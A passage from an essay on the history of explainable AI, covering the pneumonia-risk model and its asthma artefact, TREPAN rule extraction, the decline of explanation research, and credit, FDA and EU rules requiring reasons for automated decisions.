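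The doctors' explanation is plausible but was an informed guess. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a study of 2,469 people with severe sepsis, found that 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. All the patients were in intensive care, so admission to intensive care cannot account for that difference. Sepsis is a different illness and only 125 patients had stable asthma, but the result suggests that admission to intensive care may not fully explain the pneumonia pattern either.

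### Why the team held the network back

Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the network had certainly learned it too. They could have dealt with that problem, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they were more worried about patterns nobody had noticed. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death, and nobody could read the network to find out.

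By this account, the team decided that the network was too risky to try on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but its asthma weight was a single visible number that the team could change from negative to positive or set to zero.

The evidence for the decision comes from Caruana, a participant who described it about twenty years later, when he was promoting a readable alternative to neural networks. The 1997 paper supports part of his account, since it mentions the black-box weakness and the problem of having data only on hospital patients. Caruana's later paper also acknowledges help with the data and model from Gregory Cooper and Michael Fine, two leading members of the original project. His account is probably right in outline, but no document from the time records the decision or the reasons for it.

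The team also gave up less accuracy than the story suggests. Caruana and colleagues report that on one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Those figures match the results for a second set of 2,287 patients in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). The rule learner scored 0.851 on that set, which was not statistically significantly different from the network's 0.863. Logistic regression's score was oddly low. It fell from 0.828 with 1,200 training cases to 0.774 with 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. On the original 14,199 patients, the network led logistic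 regression by only about 0.02.

The 2005 paper also makes it harder to say the team had turned away from opaque models. Caruana and his co-authors estimated what would happen if hospitals followed the network's advice. Of 686 test patients, 394 would have gone home instead of 280, with five deaths or other serious outcomes in each group. They estimated that this would save $1.479 billion a year across the United States. But 132 of the 394 had actually been in hospital, and the estimate assumed they would have done just as well at home, an assumption that the asthma rule had shown can fail.

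The paper called its estimates preliminary and recommended experiments before anyone relied on them. But it argued mainly for the best possible predictions, and it did not discuss asthma or the difficulty of inspecting the network. The concern that had reportedly kept the network from being used on patients had little influence on what the group published.

Doctors did get a readable model. In *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) derived a scoring rule from the same number of hospital patients, 14,199, and checked it on about 40,000 others. MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* lists the points for doctors to add up, such as 20 for low blood sodium and 10 for fluid around the lungs. Patients with up to 90 points can usually go home. The manual adds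 that many clinicians admit anyone with low blood oxygen, whatever the total. Doctors can see how few points low oxygen adds, so they are well placed to make that exception.

### An accurate model that doctors could edit

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the original pneumonia data with a generalised additive model, which replaces each weight in logistic regression with a graph. Their version also included some pairs of facts:

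log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is the starting risk, each fⱼ is the graph for one fact, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured chart for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. For a patient whose starting log odds are −2.2 (a 10% risk), being 86 years old adds about 0.35, which raises the risk to about 14%. The program fitted the 46 single graphs first, then added charts for the ten pairs that most improved the predictions.

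| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

LogitBoost and random forests are hard to read because they combine many decision trees. On the pneumonia data, the readable model was more accurate than both, and Caruana considers it as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. Using a readable model therefore did not require giving up accuracy on this problem.

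The asthma pattern appeared in the new model as a graph that went down where a doctor would expect it to go up. Doctors could delete or redraw the graph. They could also see similar patterns, unrecognised in the original study, for chest pain and chronic lung disease. These patterns support the team's fear that the network contained other dangerous ones, although nobody has shown that it did.

Testing on more records of the same kind would not have exposed these patterns, because the test patients with asthma had received the same good care. A model that treats asthma as protective therefore predicts their survival better, and correcting it may lower its score. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths would want the uncorrected model. In a talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana also advises keeping variables like asthma in the model. If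 the builders removed asthma before training, the model could attribute some of its effect to a related fact, such as wheezing, and the pattern would be harder to spot there.

The method has two main weaknesses. First, it depends on an expert noticing that a graph looks wrong, so a false pattern that seems reasonable will survive, and a redrawn graph is only as good as the expert's judgement. Second, a model can have too many terms for anyone to check carefully. The one for predicting hospital readmission had more than 4,000, so the paper shows only the six that raised the risk most for each of three patients.

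### Recovering rules from a trained network

Other researchers kept the neural network and tried to describe what it had learned in readable rules. This is called rule extraction. Many early methods worked only with specially designed or trained networks, and others produced far too many rules to read. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, which needed only to put cases to a network and record its answers. Applied to a pneumonia network, it would work like this:

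1. **Label the cases.** TREPAN gives the network every patient in the training data and records whether the network predicts death or survival. From here on it tries to match the network's answers, even where they are wrong.
2. **Choose a question.** It looks for a test that best separates the two answers. This may be a single condition, or a combination such as "at least two of these three: over 65, confused, low blood pressure".
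3. **Invent more cases.** An ordinary decision tree runs short of data as its branches divide. TREPAN makes up extra patients who fit the branch and asks the network about them, so that it considers at least 1,000 cases for each question.
4. **Choose which branch to extend.** It gives each branch a priority equal to the share of cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree.
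5. **Stop.** A branch ends when the network gives nearly all its cases the same answer. The whole tree stops at 15 questions, to keep it readable.

Craven and Shavlik then measured the tree's accuracy (how often it was right) and its fidelity (how often it agreed with the network) on cases not used to train either one. They compared the tree with trees built by C4.5, a standard program that learns them directly from data.

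| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA sequences that start gene activity) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, though the difference on the promoter task was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 questions and C4.5's had 155. Craven and Shavlik measured comprehensibility by tree size and did not test whether people could use the trees.

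### How 97% agreement can hide the asthma problem

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 30 have asthma. The network would send all 30 home, while the extracted tree would admit them. If the tree and the network agree about the other 970, the tree's fidelity is 97%, higher than any of TREPAN's four results. A doctor who read the tree would see that it handles asthma correctly and might approve the network on that basis.

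TREPAN's way of choosing branches makes this kind of mistake more likely. A branch with 40% of the patients and 10% disagreement has a priority of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A branch containing only the asthma patients, with complete disagreement, has a priority of 0.03 × 1 = 0.03. TREPAN would work on the larger branch first, and might reach its limit of 15 questions before getting to the asthma patients. This is a sensible way to raise average agreement, but it gives no extra weight to disagreements that could be fatal.

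A tree can also give the same output as the network on a different basis. It might classify patients as safe to send home based on their youth, when the network did so based on their asthma. Such a tree does not faithfully explain the network, even for the patients on whom their outputs match. Their outputs may also stop matching when the mix of patients changes.

One remedy is to use the tree and discard the network. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* distinguishes extracting rules to get an accurate, readable model from extracting them to explain a network. For the first purpose, the tree's fidelity to the network hardly matters, because the tree makes the decisions and doctors can read all of it. On Craven and Shavlik's tasks, replacing the network with the tree would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3 percentage points.

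The pneumonia team could still have queried the network by changing only the asthma entry in each test patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk fell. Caruana's accounts do not mention anyone doing this. The test would have shown directly whether the network had learned the asthma pattern, but it works only for patterns that someone thinks to check, and the team worried mainly about patterns no one had thought of.

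### Accuracy and the decision to use a model

By Caruana's account, the pneumonia team chose a readable program over a more accurate neural network to protect patients. This is good evidence against the claim that people worry less about safety as systems become more capable. But the network was only slightly more accurate, so the team gave up little by rejecting it. A network that halved the number of deaths would have been much harder to reject, and rejecting it might have been wrong.

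Craven and Shavlik responded differently to capable networks. They developed TREPAN to explain networks because networks often predicted better than readable methods on problems where people needed to understand the result. They cite more than ten other extraction methods from 1988 to 1995, so better performance was prompting explanation research during the supposed winter. However, they gave users' confidence and scientific discovery as their reasons and did not mention preventing harm. Like an explanation facility built to win trust, a short extracted tree could also make an opaque model easier to adopt.

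## How far explanation research declined, and why

INSITE, TREPAN and the main paper on REX all came out in the 1990s, during what Mueller and colleagues call the Explainability Winter. But a few good projects can appear during a general decline, so measuring the decline requires counting papers. For *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (2020), Nunes and Jannach counted papers on how programs explain their advice to users. In August 2016 they searched four large databases of computer science papers and found 1,209 candidates. They checked every title and abstract, then the full text of the promising papers, and kept 217.

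### What the count shows

The number of papers on explanation levelled off in the 1990s, stagnated in the 2000s, and then grew considerably, even though the last period covered only six and a half years. So researchers never stopped writing about explanation. But Nunes and Jannach note that computer science as a whole was publishing more over time, so a steady number of papers on explanation was a shrinking share of the total.

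The type of paper changed too. Early papers much more often described a working tool with an explanation facility, while later ones more often proposed a new technique or tested explanations. Journals may once have been more willing to accept a description of a tool as research, which could explain some of this change.

The count also misses a lot of relevant work. It covers only explanations of a particular decision, given to the person responsible for it. It leaves out explanations meant for data scientists, and methods that extract rules from a neural network without describing how users would see them, so it would probably exclude TREPAN. It also excludes 57 papers that mentioned explanations but gave no details. The search terms included "expert system" and "recommender", but not "tutoring", "Bayesian" or "interpretability", so the count could miss researchers who kept working on explanation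 but used different terms for it.

Confalonieri and colleagues put the decline earlier, after the mid-1980s, but one of the two works they cite for this is the REX paper from 1992. The Explainable Expert Systems framework appeared in 1991, and researchers were still debating reconstructive explanation at workshops in 1993. The mid-1980s is therefore too early for the decline in research, though it is a reasonable date for the height of the commercial boom. The evidence better fits a levelling-off around 1990, followed by two decades in which the rest of computer science grew faster.

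### What systems in use could explain

Published papers don't show what explanations ordinary users received. In 2004, Lacave and Díez were surprised by how little research there had been on explanation compared with other areas of AI. They found only "isolated pieces of work", which seldom reached real applications, and judged that most expert systems at the time explained less than MYCIN had.

In 1990, Tong had thought that almost all commercial shells offered MYCIN-style explanation. If both judgements are right, practice may have got worse in between, or both could be true of the same product. MYCIN could answer questions in English and explain why it had not reached a conclusion, so a shell with only "why" and "how" commands would have been MYCIN-style and still worse than MYCIN. Neither judgement comes with a count, so nobody knows whether the proportion of advisory programs that could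 explain themselves rose or fell.

Lacave and Díez also wrote that without explanations, users could not reject a wrong recommendation, which is close to a safety concern. Few others seem to have made this their main reason for explanation. In their review of 217 papers, Nunes and Jannach took the 190 that proposed a technique or described a tool and sorted them by the purpose of the explanations. Their nine purposes include trust, persuasion and education, but not preventing harm. The closest are letting users tell the system it is wrong and helping people find defects. Most of the papers didn't state a purpose outright, so the reviewers had to infer it from passing remarks.

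### Where the work went

Some of the best work appeared after the boom, in programs that generate language. Lacave and Díez considered explanations given through dialogue in ordinary language the most sophisticated, and their examples date from 1994 to 2001. One is by Johanna Moore, who had moved from the Explainable Expert Systems project to tutoring systems.

Case-based reasoning drew some of the interest away from expert systems. It was the dominant topic at AAAI, the main American AI conference, in 1990, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). A case-based program can provide a simple explanation with almost no extra work by showing the user the old case it started from, as MYCIN did with its rule trace. By 2003 there was enough work on explaining case-based programs to justify a separate review, so Lacave and Díez left the subject out of theirs.

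Explanation research also moved into recommender systems, which suggest things like films or products. Their explanations can be as short as a note that similar users liked an item. Sellers have an interest in these explanations because, as Confalonieri and colleagues point out, persuasive ones make a purchase more likely. Much of the research in this field therefore kept the old aim of winning users' acceptance, but with lower stakes, since a bad film wastes only an evening.

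The recommender field also offers some support for the claim that capability displaced explanation. Nunes and Jannach write that machine learning became predominant in the field in the 2000s, and that researchers concentrated more on finding the right recommendations than on explaining them. This is their interpretation of the stagnation, and they don't test it against other causes. They are also describing a new field that put accuracy first, and they give little evidence about whether anyone in it had given up an earlier interest in explanation.

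Companies kept using rule-based automation but rebranded it as "business logic" in the 1990s, as the historian Thomas Haigh describes in Communications of the ACM. Oracle and other database makers built rule processing into their products. A rule in a booking system runs thousands of times a day with no user there to type WHY. An explanation facility designed for a consultation with a doctor had no obvious use there, although a customer whose booking failed might still have wanted a reason.

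Haigh found no evidence that established AI professors left for other fields in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and recent PhDs. This probably harmed explanation research especially, because MYCIN, TEIRESIAS, XPLAIN and INSITE were all doctoral projects, and there were now fewer students to build later systems.

### A market that failed without a better rival

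The expert-system market collapsed early enough to have caused the plateau. Senator cites estimates that companies were investing about $1 billion a year in the technology in 1985. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply, and reached its lowest point around 1999. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned its main project to build a self-driving land vehicle, and it later redirected its computing research from AI towards high-performance computing. Mentions of expert systems in books peaked in the late 1980s and then fell faster than mentions of AI.

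Most firms that bought expert systems found them too hard to keep up to date. The best-known success was XCON, which worked out the configuration of each computer DEC sold. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, as Haigh notes in an earlier column for Communications of the ACM, and few companies could afford that.

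*AI memories*, an account by someone who worked closely with the vendors in the 1980s, also blames the difficulty of debugging and maintaining a large collection of rules. In a comment on that account, an engineer who helped bring XCON into use at DEC recalls that new rules would send the program into endless loops, and that finding the cause took hours. People could read each rule and still fail to predict what hundreds of them would do together. Explanation was supposed to help with this problem, but the debugging tools that XCON's maintainers had were not good enough.

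Senator adds other weaknesses. Expert systems gave unreliable answers at the edges of their knowledge, could not learn, and often dealt with only a small part of a professional's job. Buyers wanted programs that already contained knowledge of their trade, but the best-known vendors sold shells that buyers had to fill with that knowledge themselves. None of those vendors exists today. On this evidence, the market failed because expert systems did less than their sellers had promised, and explanation research lost money and students along with them.

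*AI memories* lists the inability to make use of data among the reasons for the failure, so some customers may have wanted what statistical methods offered. But the market had collapsed well before most of them could buy a replacement that learned from data.

Companies also went on installing expert systems after researchers had lost interest. From 1989, a separate conference, IAAI, accepted only AI applications that were already in use. Senator counted two words in the titles of its papers:

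| Year | Papers | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

In the same years, expert systems disappeared from the titles of papers at AAAI, the research conference. At IAAI, the applications conference, "expert" was about as common in titles in 1996 (4 of 18) as in 1989 (6 of 30). The numbers are small, and a paper can describe a rule-based program without saying so in its title. But they suggest that researchers moved on while expert systems were still in use, which fits a change in funding and fashion better than the arrival of a superior product.

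### The cost of knowledge, and the missing evidence

Collecting and representing what the experts knew took more effort than any other part of building an expert system. Researchers recognised this during the boom. Senator records that AAAI first had a category for papers on "knowledge acquisition" in 1986 and grouped the subject with machine learning in 1987. Researchers were turning to learning because writing rules by hand was too slow, and they did so years before learning gave much better results.

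This cause came early enough to have contributed to the decline. It made expert systems expensive, and good explanations added to the expense because they needed extra knowledge.

Disappointing trials with users are a less likely cause of the decline. Most of the trials date from 1993 or later, too late to have caused a plateau that began around 1990, and several had favourable results. The lack of earlier trials may have done more damage, because when money became scarce, researchers had little evidence to show funders what explanation achieved.

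### How accuracy became the standard

Machine learning took over the task of producing rules, and at first it seemed likely to take over the concern for explanation too. Drummond's 2006 paper *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* reports that researchers in the early 1980s thought it very important that people could understand what a program had learned. This interest later declined, according to Drummond, at least partly because nobody could measure how understandable a program's results were. He quotes Kodratoff's 1994 complaint that "we have no precise definition of what an explanation really is". Muggleton later gave the same reason for the neglect of Michie's standards.

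Drummond's title is a response to *Machine learning as an experimental science*, an influential 1988 editorial in which Langley argued for more testing of how well programs performed. Soon afterwards, researchers began to share a collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, and routinely compared their algorithms on it. By 2006 a paper usually needed tables of such results to get into a major conference. Drummond argues that the field had ignored most of Langley's advice. Langley and Dennis Kibler had written that experiments were worthwhile only if they showed why a method succeeded or failed. They too were asking for explanations, though from researchers.

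Speech and language research went through a similar change. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered early DARPA funding as "patient money" that didn't require results. People judged a program by whether its demonstration astonished them. In the 1980s DARPA began to support what became known as the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same problem with the same training data. The programs are then scored on separate test data using a common measure, and ranked.

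There were good reasons for this. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the framework to a complaint that the glamour of theory had misled the field about actual performance. *More than Marketing?* (2024) describes how frequent scores also let researchers make steady improvements. After a decade of oversold expert systems, a funder might reasonably have preferred a score to a demonstration. But the ranking could reward only what the score measured, so a program got no credit for explaining its answers well.

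The change began early enough to affect the 1990s, but it explains only part of the decline. It took place mainly in machine learning and language research, so it helps explain why the newer methods went so long without much work on explanation, but not why people stopped writing about explanation in expert systems.

Researchers also settled on accuracy as their standard before they had made large gains in it. Drummond cites a 1993 finding that learning programs were only slightly more accurate than very simple ones on the usual datasets. The standard may even have contributed to the shift from symbolic AI to machine learning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that DARPA had the authority and money to make the framework the norm, and that this fostered the shift.

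### People who had never wanted explanations

Many of the people whose methods took over had never cared much about explanation, so they did not drop it. They came from a tradition that valued prediction above understandable models. Jones (2018), in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, traces this tradition back to military and commercial research after the Second World War. In the early 1960s, for example, engineers at the electronics company Philco used statistics to pick out features in photographs for the US Army. By the late 1960s, most researchers in this field, called pattern recognition, cared little whether a neural network worked like a brain, as long as it classified things correctly.

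The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also records that pattern recognition continued largely outside AI. In the 1990s the new field of data mining combined methods from pattern recognition, statistics and AI, and applied them to the huge databases that companies had accumulated. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman was still urging academic colleagues to put predictive accuracy first, rather than insist on models of how their data had arisen.

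If Jones is right, much of the decline happened because one community shrank and another grew. That is less damning than researchers losing interest in a danger they had recognised, though it may be no better for the public. Drummond's account is closer to the claim of lost interest, because it describes a group that had valued understandable results and then largely stopped asking for them. Both accounts are probably true of different people, but neither includes a count of how many researchers changed their minds and how many arrived with other priorities.

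### Whether better methods came soon enough

Statistical methods made real progress in speech and language well before deep learning. In 1984 a group at IBM had a system that could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed a night for each sentence. The group extended its methods to translation in the late 1980s. By about 1992, Haigh writes, statistical parsing had displaced systems based on hand-written rules in mainstream language research. At the end of the 1990s, people could dictate to a home computer.

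These dates fit the claim that capability displaced explanation, and so does Tong's 1990 explanation facility, described earlier. It was for people writing a grammar for machine translation. A translator trained on examples has no hand-written grammar to explain, so such a facility lost its purpose as that method spread. Here a readable method lost to a better one, though there is no evidence that this happened to Tong's own project. However, the facility was never meant to protect anyone from dangerous translations.

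Accuracy did not improve comparably on the tasks where explanation mattered most. In medicine, the Leeds program had been outperforming doctors at diagnosing abdominal pain since 1971, before MYCIN's explanations existed. In 1997 the neural network for pneumonia was only slightly more accurate than simpler models. Doctors who went without explanations in the 1990s generally did not get much better predictions.

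Deep learning came later still, too late to have caused a plateau in the 1990s. Neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, despite some successes such as a cheque reader that went into commercial machines in 1996. The breakthrough came in September 2012 at ImageNet, an annual contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A deep network called AlexNet achieved an error rate of 16.4%, compared with a best of 25.8% in the previous two years. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell says in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* that people tried for fifty years to write intelligent programs by hand, and found only about a decade ago that training worked much better.

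Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, question whether such a result simply shows that one method is better. Deep networks had won four other image competitions in the 16 months before ImageNet, with much less effect on the field. ImageNet was far larger than earlier contests, and its result persuaded people to judge methods in settings with plentiful data and computing power, where deep networks do best. Dotan and Milli add that deep learning typically looks better on accuracy than on interpretability, so a field that mostly measures accuracy will favour it. This is a good argument about how the field chose its priorities, but cutting errors by more than a third is valuable to anyone who needs images sorted, whatever standard they would have chosen beforehand.

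Some of the more readable methods did decline after this breakthrough. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that Bayesian networks, among other approaches, faded rapidly after deep learning took off around 2014, partly because benchmarks rewarded gains that came from larger models. But Nunes and Jannach found a clear increase in explanation research in the years before August 2016, not the further decline that would be expected if the argument applied there too. At that point DARPA's programme had not yet started and the GDPR had not taken effect.

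## Laws that require reasons: credit decisions and clinical software

Lenders in the United States had to give reasons for refusing credit even while explanation research was falling behind the rest of computer science. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a civil-rights law from the 1970s, bans discrimination in lending, and applicants can spot discrimination more easily when they know why they were refused. The duty to give reasons applies whether the lender relies on a loan officer, a table of points or a neural network, so a lender cannot lawfully stop giving them just because a more accurate method is available.

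The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal must come with specific reasons or with notice of the right to ask for them. In effect, the law requires a faithful explanation, because the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered and may not leave out a principal one. If an application passes a computer's check and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment.

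### How a scorecard produces reasons

A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several attributes, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points for each attribute with a reference value and reports the largest shortfalls. The commentary describes two acceptable reference values: the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the average for all applicants.

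In this invented example, the pass mark is 200:

| Attribute | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 60 | 70 | 10 | 95 | 35 |
| Share of credit limit used | 20 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Age of oldest account | 35 | 50 | 15 | 50 | 15 |
| Time at current address | 30 | 35 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| **Total** | **145** | **205** | **60** | **245** | **100** |

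The applicant's raw points alone would be misleading. Time at address earned fewer points than the age of the oldest account, but most people get few points for time at address, so it contributed little to the refusal.

Suppose the lender reports the two factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind a comparison group. If that group is people who only just passed, the reasons are the share of the credit limit used and the age of the oldest account. If it is all applicants, the second reason becomes the payment record. The lender can therefore lawfully give the same person either set of reasons from the same scorecard.

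The shortfalls, like the Glasgow balance sheet for indigestion, come directly from the numbers the program added up, but the notice doesn't have to include those numbers. An applicant who read the first pair of reasons and then matched the just-passed group on both would still score only 190.

The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The notice can say "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. A lender that scored the age of an applicant's car must disclose that factor if it was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. Like MYCIN's rule traces, the notice is therefore faithful to how the decision was made but does not justify it.

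### Models that do not add up points

A learned model may not assign points that a lender can compare. The lender can avoid this problem by choosing a model whose output is a sum of separate terms, such as the additive models that Caruana's group used for pneumonia. It can also keep an opaque model and estimate each input's effect by replacing that input with a reference value and running the model again. Regulation B allows any method that produces results substantially similar to those of the two accepted methods.

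It is hard to say what counts as similar when inputs interact. A model might subtract 60 points only if an applicant is using most of a credit limit *and* has no account more than two years old. Correcting either problem restores all 60 points for someone who has both, so each seems responsible for the whole penalty. But if an applicant has neither problem, adding one doesn't change the score, so each seems harmless. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change, and here they assign 30 points to each. That is a reasonable way to divide the penalty, but an applicant who received a notice listing both factors still wouldn't know that correcting one would restore all 60 points.

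The CFPB addressed complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to DS News, the agency held that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms make those reasons difficult to identify. This implies that a lender that cannot work out why its model refused people should not have used it to make those decisions.

Regulation B's sample notice, which CustomsMobile reproduces, has boxes to tick for reasons such as bankruptcy or insufficient collateral, and a space for anything else. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) considered whether lenders using AI could rely on this checklist when none of its reasons accurately or specifically described the real one. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that the agency said they could not. The trade association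 CDIA quotes a related warning that consumers may not expect data from outside their application or credit file to be a principal reason for a decision. For example, if a model penalised people for where they shopped, ticking the nearest financial reason would hide the real one.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The agency withdrew 67 documents that day, including guidance on overdrafts and medical debt, so the decision is poor evidence that it lost interest in explanation as AI improved. The NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

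The duty to give reasons remains in force in late 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, and none of them ends the duty. One, however, makes the reasons less useful. It eliminates the "effects test", under which a lending practice that looked neutral could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. Applicants can still learn that an odd factor led to a refusal, but they can't use that test to challenge the refusal. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* calls the new rule a severe blow to fair lending enforcement.

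### Medical software that a clinician can check

For clinical software, American law rewards explanation instead of demanding it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support programs from regulation as medical devices, which can require clearance or approval before sale. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
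2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, instead of relying primarily on them.

The fourth condition resembles the view of MYCIN's builders that doctors responsible for a decision must understand the advice behind it. A developer who cannot meet this condition may still sell the program but must comply with the device rules.

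The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the conditions in non-binding guidance. The latest version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January and replaced one from earlier that month. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued the earlier version without seeking public comment, and that the agency's commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

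The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the fourth condition by identifying the program's inputs and explaining in plain language how they built and tested it. The description should help doctors judge whether the data came from patients like theirs. With each recommendation it makes, the program should also show the relevant facts about the patient and anything missing or unexpected in the record. The FDA's advice applies however complex the program is, and whether or not its workings are proprietary.

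In one of the FDA's examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure can qualify if it identifies the guidelines behind the list and shows how the patient matches their criteria. In another, a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram report does not qualify, because doctors can't see which items in the patient's record it considered or which ones most influenced its suggestions. Its labelling says that the developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the FDA does not accept a description of the training data as a substitute for reasons. Both examples are illustrations, and the guidance contains no data on how often real products fall short.

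#### When there is no time to read the reasons

The FDA does not think a program for urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check its advice. The agency warns of automation bias, a form of over-reliance in which doctors follow bad advice or fail to act because no alert appeared. This concern is more clearly about safety than the reasons most builders of expert systems gave for making their programs explain themselves.

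Digitalis, the drug in Swartout's work on XPLAIN, illustrates the boundary. A program can qualify if it flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a form of digitalis. A program that assesses the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote remains a device, because it gives a specific, urgent direction. Many cases will be less clear, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

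The exemption has two weaknesses as an incentive to explain. First, software that analyses medical images is a device however well its output is explained, so its developers gain nothing under the Act by explaining it. Image analysis is where deep learning had its breakthrough. Second, for software that does qualify, the law is based on the assumption that doctors who can review the basis for advice will rely on their own judgement. Haag's average suggests that explaining a prediction does little to make people's decisions more accurate, and Dhaliwal found that people opened few explanations when they strongly agreed with the program. The FDA says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases".

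### The European right to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her uncreditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer, whom the courts call CK, that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information contradicted the facts. If so, Dun & Bradstreet gave CK an unfaithful explanation when she asked for reasons.

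An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule. She could then have checked whether the explanation was true. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled instead that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Companies must explain even complex systems, but neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because people could not easily understand them.

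The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. In the scorecard example, the applicant would learn which improvements would have raised the total to 200. Regulation B does not require this. Such an explanation is more useful than a list of factors, but several changes might each have reversed the decision, and a company could choose to mention only the least embarrassing one.

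People may also be unable to check what a company tells them. If the company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This check is independent but slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and more than five years later judges were still working out what the company had to tell CK.

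Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for people affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems. They can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 can also cover a decision that a person makes using an AI system's output. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

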